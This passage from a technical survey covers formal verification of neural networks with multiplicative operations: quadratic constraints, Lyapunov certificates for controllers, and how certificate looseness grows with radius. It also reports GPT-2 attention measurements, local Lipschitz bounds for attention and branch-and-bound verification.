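Here the valley constraints raised the certified radius from 2.74 to 3.52. This increased the certified disc's area from 31% to 51% of that of the largest disc consistent with simulation.

The three-state system has six different products of state entries. Liao and colleagues tried several combinations of the constraint types. Simulation gives an upper limit of 2.43 on the radius, because at least one trajectory that starts at that radius does not converge.

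| Constraints | Number | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 9 | 0.717 |
| with cross-product | 63 | 0.790 |
| with rank-3 valley | 13 | 0.849 |
| with rank-2 valley | 19 | 1.204 |
| with both valley types | 23 | 1.337 |
| with both valley types and cross-product | 77 | 1.337 |

The valley constraints enlarge the volume of the certified ball by a factor of 6.5. The 54 cross-product constraints help less than the four rank-3 constraints and add nothing once both types of valley constraint are used. The best radius is still only 55% of the upper limit. Some of the shortfall may come from using a ball as the bounding set $E$ in every run, since the shape of $E$ can also be optimized. The gains also depend on the system. On a four-state model of shear flow from earlier work, the new constraints brought only a small improvement.

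### Constraints that hold only over infinite time

Robust control also has integral quadratic constraints, which link signals at different times. If $c_k$ is the value of some quadratic form at step $k$, such a constraint requires the sum of the $c_k$ to be nonnegative, but not each $c_k$. Yin and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, where the sum is nonnegative up to every finite time, from soft ones, where only the sum over infinite time must be nonnegative.

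The level-set argument works with hard constraints but not directly with soft ones. Suppose the matrix inequality gives $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k)) - c_k$, with $c_0 = -1$, $c_1 = 1$ and all later values zero. The infinite sum is 0, so the soft constraint holds. But if $V$ starts at 0.5, it may be 1.5 after one step. The state may then be outside the ellipsoid, where the local constraints on the products no longer apply, so we can't rely on $c_1$ to bring $V$ back down.

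With a hard constraint, summing the inequalities up to any time $N$ gives $V(x(N+1)) \le V(x(0))$. The function may rise from one step to the next but never above its starting value, which is enough for the induction. All the product constraints above are hard because they hold separately at each moment. Yin and colleagues also use a hard constraint that compares a neuron's input and output at consecutive steps, which captures its slope bound. This constraint adds one state per neuron to the matrix $P$. They note that soft constraints can also be used, and cite work that does so.

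### What four control studies certified

Yin and colleagues analysed a controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons that balances an inverted pendulum. Their proof combines a level set with interval propagation. The ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$ keeps the first layer's input $W_ix$ within $\pm\delta_i$ exactly when

$$W_iP^{-1}W_i^\top \le \delta_i^2,$$

and intervals then give the sets for the remaining layers. In the pendulum example, they assumed that these inputs stay within 0.1 of zero and that the angle stays within 0.73 radians (42°), then checked both assumptions against the resulting ellipse. The pendulum and its controller contain no products of signals. But the inequality applies to any linear function of the state, so with rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in place of $W_i$ it would confine the queries and keys of an attention layer that reads the state.

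Strässer and colleagues designed controllers for systems in which the state multiplies the control input. Their gain-scheduled controller is a ratio that depends on the measured state, so it can adapt to the current value of the bounded factor. The simplest example is

$$z^+ = z + (z+1)u.$$

At $z = -1$ the input has no effect, so no method can certify a region that contains this point. For $z^2 \le 0.9$, both a linear and a gain-scheduled controller are provably stable. The certified limit on how much the loop amplifies a disturbance is 19.49 for the linear controller and 1.001 for the gain-scheduled one, $u = -z/(1+z)$, which cancels the old state completely. When the design had to keep the amplification below 1.5, the linear controller's certified region shrank to $z^2 \le 0.11$, while the gain-scheduled controller's region covered $z^2 \le 0.9999$.

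A disturbance can also push the state outwards from the surface $V = 1$ and so out of the level set. The proof therefore holds only for disturbances small enough that the decrease of $V$ outweighs this push.

Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati use Petersen's lemma to obtain conditions in which the bounding ellipsoid and the level set are the same set, so they need no separate inclusion condition. The solver chooses the shape of this set. They report computation times for systems with up to 200 states. An older method that certifies a polytope took about as long with 14 states. The large test systems were stacked copies of the two-state system above, so these runs measure speed but don't show how tight the regions are for systems with hundreds of interacting states.

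On a single copy, Petersen's lemma gives smaller regions than the method of Liao and colleagues. Its best ellipse has an area of 12.8, and the union of all the ellipses that the search found has an area of 16.0. The disc of radius 3.52 has an area of 39, and even the disc from the Cauchy–Schwarz constraint alone has an area of 23.5. On a nine-state model of shear flow, however, Petersen's lemma gave larger regions than the quadratic-constraint method of Kalur and colleagues, as measured by the sum of the squared semi-axes. The advantage of Petersen's lemma in speed is clearer than any advantage in tightness.

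In these studies, any products are in the plant, the physical system under control. In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés (2025) allow one factor to be learned. Their plant model contains the term $\Psi(u)z$, where $\Psi$ is a trained network that maps the control input $u$ to a matrix and $z$ is the state. The proof has to keep only the state within a bounded set. It uses a global slope bound for the activations inside $\Psi$ and the full-block constraints of Strässer and colleagues for the product, with the state as the bounded factor.

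The example has four states, two inputs and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The printed size of the region is too large for the printed bounding set, a four-dimensional ball of radius 0.08. An ellipsoid inside that ball has a sum of squared semi-axes of at most 0.0256, but the reported value is 0.1959. The numbers would be consistent if the set were $\|z\|^2 \le 0.08$, a ball of radius 0.28. The guarantee applies to the model containing the trained networks, not to the functions that the networks approximate.

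| Study | Product | What it does | Size of examples | Region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | none | analyses a neural controller | 2 states, 64 neurons (pendulum) | ellipse with angles within 0.73 radians |
| Strässer and colleagues | state × input, in the plant | designs a gain-scheduled controller | 1 to 3 states | disc of radius 0.59 (two-state model of cattle growth) |
| Enayati Kafshgarkolaei and Hemati | state × state and state × input, in the plant | analyses stability or designs a linear controller | 2 to 9 states, timed up to 200 | ellipse of area 12.8 (two-state system) |
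| Shah and Cortés | learned matrix × state | designs a nonlinear controller | 4 states, 2 inputs | squared semi-axes reported to sum to 0.1959 |

The regions belong to different systems, so comparing their sizes does not show which method is better. None of the four covers a product of two learned signals, such as a query and a key.

### Comparing two trajectories

A slope bound on a product also requires both of the runs being compared to stay in the bounding set, because the bound depends on their midpoint. Shah and Cortés include this requirement in their definition of an incremental constraint, which specifies a permitted set for each of the two points.

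The one-state system shows the effect. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be two trajectories of $\dot x = -x + x^2$, with difference $e = x_1 - x_2$. Then

$$\dot e = -(1 - x_1 - x_2)\,e,$$

so the trajectories approach each other only while $x_1 + x_2 < 1$. If both stay within $|x| \le \alpha$, this is certain for $\alpha < \tfrac12$, half the limit for convergence to zero. Confining just one of them is not enough. With $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, the sum is 1.3 and the gap of 0.5 initially widens, although both trajectories eventually reach zero.

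A proof that two trajectories converge must first confine each one to a level set, and only then can it use the slope bounds. A Lyapunov function of the difference between the trajectories cannot supply this bounding set, because they can be close together while both are far outside it. The proof is easier if one trajectory is a known equilibrium, since only the other must be confined. A robustness certificate for a single forward pass is similarly easy, because the perturbed input lies in a ball centred on the nominal input.

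Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, apply such a comparison to a transformer with ordinary query-key products. The transformer reads a history of noisy measurements and sets the cost weights of a controller that plans a few steps ahead. Instead of quadratic constraints they use norm bounds, in which the sensitivity of attention grows with the length of the history and with the product of the query, key and value weight norms. If $\rho$ is the contraction rate of the controlled plant and $\mathcal A$ that of the transformer, the loop is stable when

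$$(1 - \rho)(1 - \mathcal A) > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two influence each other.

If the weights are suitably scaled, layer normalization and bounded outputs keep the transformer's own state in a fixed set. But the bounds on the plant's state and on the transformer's input are assumptions. A complete proof would have to show that the loop keeps these signals within bounds, which the Lyapunov proofs do with a level set. Training also only penalizes violations of the stability condition, so a certificate would require checking the condition on the final weights.

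In simulation, four robots had to swap places. Enforcing $\mathcal A < 1$ alone led to collisions in 5 of 15 trials, while training for the full loop condition led to none. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the theory that a stable network does not guarantee a stable loop.

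## How fast do the certificates loosen as the bounding set grows?

A larger bounding set lets a certificate cover more inputs, but every local constraint on a product weakens as the set grows. Three measures of this weakening depend differently on the set's size, and a single product $w = xy$ is enough to show how. Let each factor stay within $\varepsilon$ of its nominal value, $x_0$ or $y_0$.

The absolute gap grows with the square of the half-width $\varepsilon$. At the centre of the box, the McCormick planes allow $w$ to differ from the true product by up to $\varepsilon^2$ in either direction, wherever the box lies.

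The relative gap is this error divided by the length of the interval over which the true product varies. If $x_0$ and $y_0$ are both at least $\varepsilon$, that length is $2\varepsilon(x_0 + y_0)$, so the relative gap is $\varepsilon/(2(x_0 + y_0))$ and grows linearly in $\varepsilon$. If the box is centered at zero, the product varies from $-\varepsilon^2$ to $\varepsilon^2$, and the relative gap is one half however small the box is.

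The certified gain is the largest factor by which the product can amplify a change in its inputs. For nonnegative $x_0$ and $y_0$ it equals $\sqrt{(x_0+\varepsilon)^2 + (y_0+\varepsilon)^2}$, which is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ when $x_0 = y_0 = 0$. As shown earlier, no smaller constant works, so the gain's growth with $\varepsilon$ comes from the product itself.

| Half-width ε | Largest gap | Relative gap around (1, 1) | Relative gap around (0, 0) | Gain around (1, 1) | Gain around (0, 0) |
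|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.25% | 50% | 1.43 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.5% | 50% | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Ataei calls a certificate second-order if its gap shrinks with the square of the radius, and first-order if the gap shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The difference matters most when the permitted gap is small. Making that gap 100 times smaller reduces the usable radius by a factor of 10 for a second-order certificate and by a factor of 100 for a first-order one.

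### The cost of treating coordinates separately

The growth law does not specify the constant in front of $\varepsilon^2$, which can be large for attention scores. If the query and the key deviate from their nominal values by $\delta$ and $\delta'$, each of length at most $\rho$, then the bilinear part of their dot product, $\delta^\top\delta'$, is at most $\rho^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

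A verifier that applies McCormick planes to each coordinate uses only the fact that each entry of $\delta$ and $\delta'$ lies in $[-\rho, \rho]$. At $\delta = \delta' = 0$, the planes allow each of the $d_k$ products to equal $\rho^2$, for a total of $d_k\rho^2$. Adding the ball constraints doesn't lower this bound, because both balls contain zero. For $d_k = 64$, the bound is 64 times the true maximum of $\rho^2$. If the deviations ranged over boxes instead, all 64 products could reach $\rho^2$ at once and the bound would be exact.

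This factor has little effect at small radii, where the linear terms dominate. Suppose the nominal query and key are the same vector of length 8, such as one with 64 entries of 1. The dot product can then rise by at most $16\rho + \rho^2$, while the coordinate-wise bound on the rise is $16\rho + 64\rho^2$.

| ρ as a share of the vector's length | True largest rise | Coordinate-wise bound | Excess |
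|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.128 | 0.132 | 3% |
| 1% | 1.286 | 1.690 | 31% |
| 10% | 13.44 | 53.76 | 300% |

### A sum of maxima

The factor of 64 is a case of a general result that Ataei proves for all verifiers that give each operation its own affine bounds, including bound propagation. The result concerns the remainder of a function, which is the function minus its nominal value and its linear part. The remainder and its gradient are both zero at the nominal input.

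Suppose a quantity is a sum of such remainders, one per operation, and an affine function bounds each remainder from above on the box of its inputs. The value of an affine function at the centre of a box is the average of its values at two opposite corners, so it is at least the average of the remainder's values at those corners, even though the remainder is zero at the centre. These excesses add up because the nominal input is the centre of every box. The certified bound is at least a sum of separate maxima, while the true worst case is the maximum of the sum.

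For operations of one variable with constant curvature, the ratio has a simple form. Let operation $o$ have curvature $\kappa_o \ge 0$ and read the input along the vector $g_o$. The remainder is then

$$\tfrac12\sum_o\kappa_o(g_o^\top\delta)^2 = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta, \qquad H = \sum_o\kappa_o\,g_og_o^\top.$$

On a ball of radius $\rho$, its maximum is $\frac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Bounding the operations separately gives at least $\frac12\rho^2$ times the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. The separate bound is therefore too large by at least the ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue, which is the effective rank of $H$. This ratio is 1 if all the operations read the same direction and can be as large as the rank of $H$. The Shor relaxation avoids this loss because it is exact over a single ball.

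The smallest example is $\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$ on a disc of radius $\rho$, where the maximum is $\rho^2$ but bounding each term separately gives $2\rho^2$. The gap is much larger in layer normalization. The second-order change in the variance of $d$ entries is at most $\rho^2/d$, but bounding each squared entry separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the separate bound is 767 times larger.

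For a single layer, this lower limit does not depend on the slopes of the planes, so tuning them cannot remove it. In the earlier example with $x = 2 + \delta$ and $y = 2\delta$, the remainder $w - 4\delta = 2\delta^2$ has a true minimum of 0. The best McCormick plane gave −2, and the result implies that no other plane could have done better. Tuning can still help when the certified quantity has a linear part, as it did for $w$ and for $w - 8\delta$.

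### Growth through layers

Luo and colleagues state the standard rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. If each layer has a constant of 2, a radius of 0.01 grows to 1.28 after seven layers.

Products make the radius grow faster than this, because their gain depends on the radius that has already accumulated. If two factors both lie within $r$ of 1, their product lies within $2r + r^2$ of 1. Repeating this step from $r = 0.01$ gives

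$$0.0201,\;\; 0.0406,\;\; 0.0829,\;\; 0.173,\;\; 0.375,\;\; 0.890,\;\; 2.57.$$

The quadratic term contributes 0.5% of the radius at the first step but almost a third at the seventh. Since $1 + 2r + r^2 = (1 + r)^2$, the radius after $n$ steps is $1.01^{2^n} - 1$, which reaches about 26,600 at the tenth step.

Whether the true radius grows this fast depends on how the two factors vary together. If each layer squares its input, the extreme values occur. If each layer computes $x(2 - x)$, both factors stay within $r$ of 1 but move in opposite directions. With $x = 1 + \delta$ the output is $1 - \delta^2$, so the true radius is 0.0001 after one layer and keeps shrinking. A verifier that tracks only radii certifies a radius of 2.57 after seven layers for both networks. Affine bounds in terms of $x$ can distinguish the networks, because the linear terms $\delta$ and $-\delta$ cancel in the second.

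### Separating the product from the softmax

The output of an attention head has three sources of looseness: the query–key products, the softmax, and the products of attention weights with values. Ataei bounds the gap of the full-head moment relaxation by a sum with one term for each:

$$\text{gap} \le K + \eta R + \tfrac12\sum_j\left(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} - a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}\right)\nu_j.$$

Here $R$ is half the range of the values along the chosen output direction, and $\nu_j$ is the most the perturbation can move the value of key $j$. $a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}$ and $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}$ are the lower and upper bounds on that key's attention weight.

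The scores contribute the term $\eta R$, where $\eta$ is the largest value of the bilinear bound $\|Q\|\rho\rho'$ over all keys. This term is zero if the query is fixed.

The softmax term $K$ comes from the straight line that bounds the exponential from above. If the logarithm of a weight can vary over an interval of width $\omega$, the line exceeds the exponential by at most $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}\omega^2/8$. The relaxation can therefore overstate the attention on key $j$, which raises the bound only if that key's value exceeds the head's average output. For this reason, $K$ weights the excess by a bound on how far the key's value can exceed the output.

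The last term exists because the relaxation allows correlations between a weight and its key's perturbation that no input produces. The weight's uncertainty and the value's movement are both proportional to the radius, so their product is proportional to the radius squared.

All three terms shrink with the square of the radius, and either the product or the softmax is enough to cause a gap of that order. The earlier two-by-two example over boxes, which involves only the product, has a gap of $0.83\rho^2$ when the half-widths are $\rho$. To isolate the softmax, Ataei fixes the query and lets one key vary in a disc, with its score depending on one axis and its value on the other. The proof starts from a worst-case input and raises only the attention weight, so every lifted product is the product of actual numbers. In the case Ataei solved numerically, the gap was between $0.0080\rho^2$ and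 $0.0122\rho^2$.

A simpler certificate needs no moment matrix. It computes an interval for each score, derives the attention patterns that these intervals allow, and lets the values vary independently of the pattern. Its gap is at most $R$ times the score width, so it is first-order. An example with two keys shows that this order cannot be improved. One key has score $t/2$ and value $-2t$ for $t$ in $[-\rho, \rho]$, and the other has score 0 and value −1. As in the earlier two-key example, the bound combines a score and a value that never occur together. The relative gap is 17% at $\rho = 0.1$ and still 14.6% at $\rho = 0.01$.

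Wide score intervals add little to the first-order gap if one key always scores far above the rest. When the lowest score of one key exceeds the highest score of every other key by a margin $\gamma$, the gap for $n$ keys is at most $4(n-1)e^{-\gamma}R$. For five keys and a margin of 8, the bound is about 0.5% of $R$.

The second-order growth also depends on a single constraint, which limits the variance of each lifted weight to what its interval allows. Ataei replaced it with a weaker constraint that uses only the fact that each weight lies between 0 and 1. On synthetic heads, the growth exponent of the gap with respect to the radius fell from about 2 to between 1.10 and 1.35. The weaker constraint permits a standard deviation of up to one half at any radius, so the correlation between weight and value shrinks only in proportion to the radius.

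### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested these growth laws on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, with five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token the head read, including the query, could vary within a ball around its normalized value. The ball's radius was a fixed fraction of the token vector's length, called the relative radius. The certificates bounded the component of the head's output along its nominal output.

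The main comparison used the fifth token as the query, which attends to five keys including its own. Over relative radii from 0.001 to 0.005, the certificate's gap grew as the radius to a median power of 2.04 for the second-order certificate and 1.06 for the first-order one. The output's range grew as the radius to the power 1.00. The next table gives the gap relative to this range. Its results for the two largest radii also include queries at the ninth and thirteenth tokens.

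| Relative radius | Cases | Median gap, second-order | Median gap, first-order | Second-order gap within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 720 | 0.93% | 20.5% | 100% |
| 0.002 | 720 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 720 | 4.8% | 23.3% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 2,160 | 13.5% | 32.2% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 2,160 | 21.2% | 34.9% | 24% |

The values in the second-order column double when the radius doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, as the law for a nonzero nominal point predicts. The jump to 13.5% at 0.01 is partly due to the longer contexts, since the median for the fifth token alone is 9.8%, almost exactly what linear growth would give. These percentages may slightly overstate the gap, because Ataei measured it against the worst input a search found, which may not be the true worst case.

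The usable radii are small because the scores are sensitive. The widest interval for the logarithm of an attention weight typically had a width of 240 to 265 times the relative radius, so the width reached 1 when the perturbation was about 0.4% of a token's length. All the methods were loose on synthetic heads for widths between 1 and 8, and 94% of the GPT-2 cases fell in this range at a relative radius of 0.01. Over boxes, the hardness result already rules out any efficient method that is accurate on every head when scores vary by about one unit. Certifying a winning key did not help either, because this was possible in only two of 6,480 cases.

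The softmax term explains much of the variation between heads. Ataei found a rank correlation of 0.76 across cases between the gap and the slack of the exponential's upper bound. Weighting the slack by the values, as $K$ does, raised the correlation to 0.93. Most of the raw slack came from keys with little attention and low values, which cannot raise the bound. The full three-term bound overestimated the gap, which was 21% of the bound in the median case and 56% at most.

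Fixing the query removes the score term and makes the exact worst case computable. The median relative gap of the second-order certificate then fell from 1.9% to 0.39% at a relative radius of 0.002, and from 9.8% to 2.2% at 0.01. This whole difference can't be attributed to the query–key product, because a varying query also widened the intervals for the log-weights by a factor of about 2.4. The slack of the exponential grows with the square of that width, so it increased by a factor of nearly 6. The relative gap is also divided by the output's range, which changes when the query varies. The experiment therefore shows that a varying query makes certification harder, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap is due to the bilinear term alone.

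### How bound propagation compares

CROWN is a widely used form of bound propagation, and α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of the bounds by gradient descent. Ataei ran both on the same heads, perturbations and output directions, always with the fifth token as the query. The table shows median relative gaps.

| Query | Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
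| fixed | 0.002 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.39% |
| fixed | 0.01 | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| fixed | 0.02 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| varying | 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.93% |
| varying | 0.002 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| varying | 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

With a fixed query, CROWN's gap also grows roughly with the square of the radius, but the moment relaxation has a smaller constant, and CROWN's gap stays 3.8 to 4.7 times as large. With a varying query, this ratio increases from 7.8 at a relative radius of 0.001 to 22 at 0.01, where CROWN's gap is more than twice the output's range. If a 10% gap is acceptable, interpolating between the measured radii gives the moment relaxation a usable radius more than eight times CROWN's.

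The moment relaxation was tighter in all 5,760 cases, by at least a factor of two in 96% of them. Tuning α-CROWN further, for up to 500 iterations, changed the median ratio by less than 0.1%. This is what one would expect if the looseness came from bounding operations separately, but the proof covers only remainders, and a head's output also has a linear part. The comparison did not include zonotopes.

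Ataei tested the sum-of-maxima result more directly on actual remainders. In each of 132 cases, one token at the input of a GPT-2 block varied in a ball with a relative radius between 0.0005 and 0.002, and the certified quantity was the effect of the block's remainder on a head in the next block. The second derivatives at the nominal input can be used to predict how loose a verifier should be if it bounds each operation separately, and the median prediction was a factor of 140. The effective rank contributed a factor of about 11. The remaining factor of about 14 came from terms of opposite sign that could not cancel and from products whose two factors depended on different directions of the perturbation.

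At relative radii up to 0.001, the rank correlation between the predicted looseness and CROWN's actual looseness was 0.98. CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum. The block's activation function and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of this sum when the softmax was counted as one operation.

These cases cover one block and one downstream head, and the experiments with the second-order certificate used contexts of at most 13 tokens. The results confirm the growth laws for these perturbations but do not give a certificate for a complete language model.

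### Local Lipschitz bounds for attention

A certificate can also bound the whole attention layer with a single formula, which avoids solving an optimization problem for each input. *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) derives such a formula, called LoFAST. It bounds how far the output can move from its value at one fixed input. A local Lipschitz constant is more demanding because its bound must hold between every pair of inputs in the set.

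Suppose the inputs $(x, y)$ to the product $xy$ lie within $\rho$ of a nominal pair $(x_0, y_0)$ of length $N$. The product then differs from its nominal value by at most $N\rho + \rho^2/2$, which is a gain of $N + \rho/2$. The local Lipschitz constant on the same disc is $N + \rho$, so it grows twice as fast with the radius. The smaller number is enough for a robustness certificate, because the comparison is always with the nominal pair.

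For attention, let $X$ contain one token per row, and let $\rho$ limit the Euclidean length of all the changes taken together. With one head, $M = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ and $V = W_VW_O$, the bound is

$$\zeta\rho + \rho\left(\|MX^\top\| + \|XM\| + \rho\|M\|\right)\left(\|XV\| + \rho\|V\|\right).$$

The derivation splits the change in the output into two parts. With the attention weights fixed, the output depends linearly on the tokens, and $\zeta$ is the exact norm of this linear map. For the part due to changing weights, expanding the scores into linear and bilinear terms gives the first bracket, and the perturbed values give the second. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the softmax. Using the constant of 1/2 that Luo and colleagues prove would halve everything after $\zeta\rho$.

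The formula is cubic in $\rho$, so the gain it certifies grows quadratically. This is one power of $\rho$ more than for a single product, because attention multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the attention weights by values. The cubic growth cannot be accurate at large radii, because every output of the head is an average of value vectors, so its distance from the nominal output can eventually grow at most linearly.

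Havens and colleagues applied the bound to vision transformers trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They limited the norms of the weights during training and replaced layer normalization with a projection onto a ball. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method certified as correctly classified, for three $\ell_2$ radii. The comparison method, α,β-CROWN, extends α-CROWN.

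| Attention layers | LoFAST, 0.02 | LoFAST, 0.05 | LoFAST, 0.1 | α,β-CROWN, 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 41.2 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 42.9 | failed |
| 5 | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 | failed |

Depth hardly affects LoFAST's certificates at a radius of 0.02 but removes most of them at 0.1. The radius certified for one layer becomes the input radius of the next, so the higher powers of $\rho$ matter more with each layer. α,β-CROWN did better than LoFAST at the smallest radius but overflowed numerically at larger ones. Havens and colleagues found that an earlier local Lipschitz bound certified nothing useful on this dataset.

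Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, bounds the change in the most affected token instead of the change in all tokens together. The resulting constant does not depend on the number of tokens. For one head whose tokens have length at most $B$, the local gain is at most

$$\|W_O\|\,\|W_V\|\left(1 + \frac{2\theta B^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\|W_Q\|\,\|W_K\|\right).$$

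The factor $\theta$ describes how sensitive the softmax is at the current attention weights. It equals $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ and $1-p$ are the total weights of two groups of keys, divided to make these totals as equal as possible. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if one key has all the weight. On a whole bounding set, where the weights can vary, Emadi replaces $\theta$ with 1.

This bound grows quadratically with the norm of the tokens, as do the local bounds that Luo and colleagues collected. But it hardly depends on the perturbation radius when perturbations are small. If normalized tokens have norm $\sqrt{768}$ and may move by 1% of that, $B^2$ increases by only 2%. The bound is already large at the nominal input, where the coefficient $2B^2/\sqrt{d_k}$ is 192 for $d_k = 64$, not counting the weight norms.

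A head that focuses on a few keys can still have a large $\theta$. The weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 give $\theta = 1$ because they split into two equal halves, and even a key with a weight of 0.9 leaves $\theta = 0.36$. Emadi measured lower bounds on $\theta$ in three early training runs of language models with 774 million parameters. Attention became much more concentrated during these runs, but the median lower bound stayed close to 1 in every layer sampled. For at least half of the queries sampled in each layer, this concentration therefore barely reduced the quadratic term.

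Havens and colleagues report that Castin, Ablin and Peyré model attention with measure theory and analyse its regularity using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A constant for it cannot be compared directly with a bound on the change in one token or in all tokens together.

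## What makes the bounds tighter, and at what cost?

Local constraints on a product weaken as the bounding set grows, so a verifier can tighten them by splitting the set into pieces. It certifies a bound for each piece using constraints fitted to that piece, and the worst of these bounds is valid for the whole set.

On a box with half-widths $\varepsilon_x$ and $\varepsilon_y$, the largest McCormick gap for $xy$ is $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y$. Splitting the interval of $x$ in half gives two boxes, each with half this gap. Splitting both intervals in half gives four boxes, each with a quarter of it, and so does splitting the interval of $x$ alone into four equal parts. Any grid of $N$ equal boxes has a largest gap of $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_y/N$, so for a single product it doesn't matter which factor the verifier splits.

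Cutting the input can do better, because it may narrow both factors at once. In the earlier example with $x = 2 + \delta$ and $y = 2\delta$, no plane could prove more than $w - 4\delta \ge -2$, although the true minimum is 0. If the range of $\delta$ is cut at zero, $x - 2$ and $y$ have the same sign on each side, so $(x-2)y \ge 0$, which rearranges to $w \ge 2y = 4\delta$. This is a McCormick plane of each smaller box, and it gives the exact minimum. The limit was −2 before the cut because the nominal input was the centre of the box, whereas now it is a corner. The choice of plane still matters, because the one that the first transformer verifier always used still gives −2 on the piece with negative $\delta$.

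For attention scores, splitting quickly produces too many boxes. A score with $d_k = 64$ is a sum of 64 products. If every query and key entry has half-width $\varepsilon$, the products' gaps add up to $64\varepsilon^2$ before scaling. Splitting one query entry halves one of the 64 gaps. Splitting ten entries produces 1,024 boxes and lowers the total only to $59\varepsilon^2$. Halving the total requires splitting all 64 query entries, which produces about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ boxes.

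The softmax depends on these entries only through the score, so a verifier can split the score's interval instead. Halving one score interval makes two pieces, however long the vectors are, and halving the score intervals of five keys makes at most 32. The inputs with a score below the midpoint form a curved region rather than a box, but the score is linear in the entries of the moment matrix, so the verifier can express the split as a single linear constraint. The split tightens the bounds on the softmax but does not change the constraints on the query–key product.

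### Branch-and-bound on products and gates

With branch-and-bound, a verifier can cut pieces as needed instead of cutting everything in advance. It keeps a list of pieces, discards each piece on which the property is proved, and cuts the others further. The proof is complete when the list is empty, and it fails if time runs out first.

Branching became standard for ReLU networks because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so one cut there removes the gap. A product remains nonlinear after any cut, so some gap remains. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branching to such operations with a framework called GenBaB. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

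GenBaB splits the range of a signal, which may feed several operations. For example, an LSTM's cell state feeds both a product with the forget gate and a tanh, so one split tightens the bounds on both operations. To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of later signals after a split.

The best cut leaves the smallest total volume between the lower and upper bounds. For a bare product, the volume over a piece is proportional to the square of the piece's width. Cutting at a fraction $p$ of the interval therefore leaves $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of the original volume, which is smallest at the midpoint.

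Gates are different. Take $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$ with $a$ in $[-3, 3]$ and $b$ in $[-2, 2]$. The product step has a largest gap of 3.14. Cutting $a$ at its midpoint, 0, leaves a gap of 0.28 on the left piece but 2.86 on the right, because SiLU does most of its rising there. Cutting at $a = 1.56$, where SiLU is halfway between its lowest and highest values, leaves 1.57 on both. (These figures don't include the error from replacing SiLU with straight lines.)

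GenBaB looks up its cutting points in a table, which it computes once per model. Computing the table took about 12 minutes for the LSTMs and vision transformers, and a table for operations with two inputs uses 800 megabytes.

The verifier also has to choose which signal to cut. GenBaB quickly estimates the certified bound that each candidate would give. It updates the bounds of the operations that use the signal, then uses affine bounds stored from the initial pass to go directly to the network's input. An older rule, designed for ReLUs, ignores part of the linear terms. On four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer and GeLU, an activation close to SiLU, the verifier proved 44 of 100 cases without branching, 64 with the older rule and midpoint cuts, 74 with the new rule, and 82 with the new rule and the table. With 500 neurons per layer, the older rule and the full method both proved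 39.

The next table gives results for networks that contain products. Each case is an image whose pixels may all change slightly, and each has a time limit of 300 seconds. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The last column counts the images for which an attack found no wrong label, which is the most that any verifier could verify.

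| Model | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all operations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, handwritten digits | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 units | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 units | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
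| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Branching produces large gains on vision transformers, but nearly all of them come from branching on the ReLUs. Extending branching to products, exponentials and divisions adds one or two images per model. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, branching adds two to five. A transformer with SwiGLU layers has no ReLUs either, so the vision transformer results are weak evidence of how much branching would help it.

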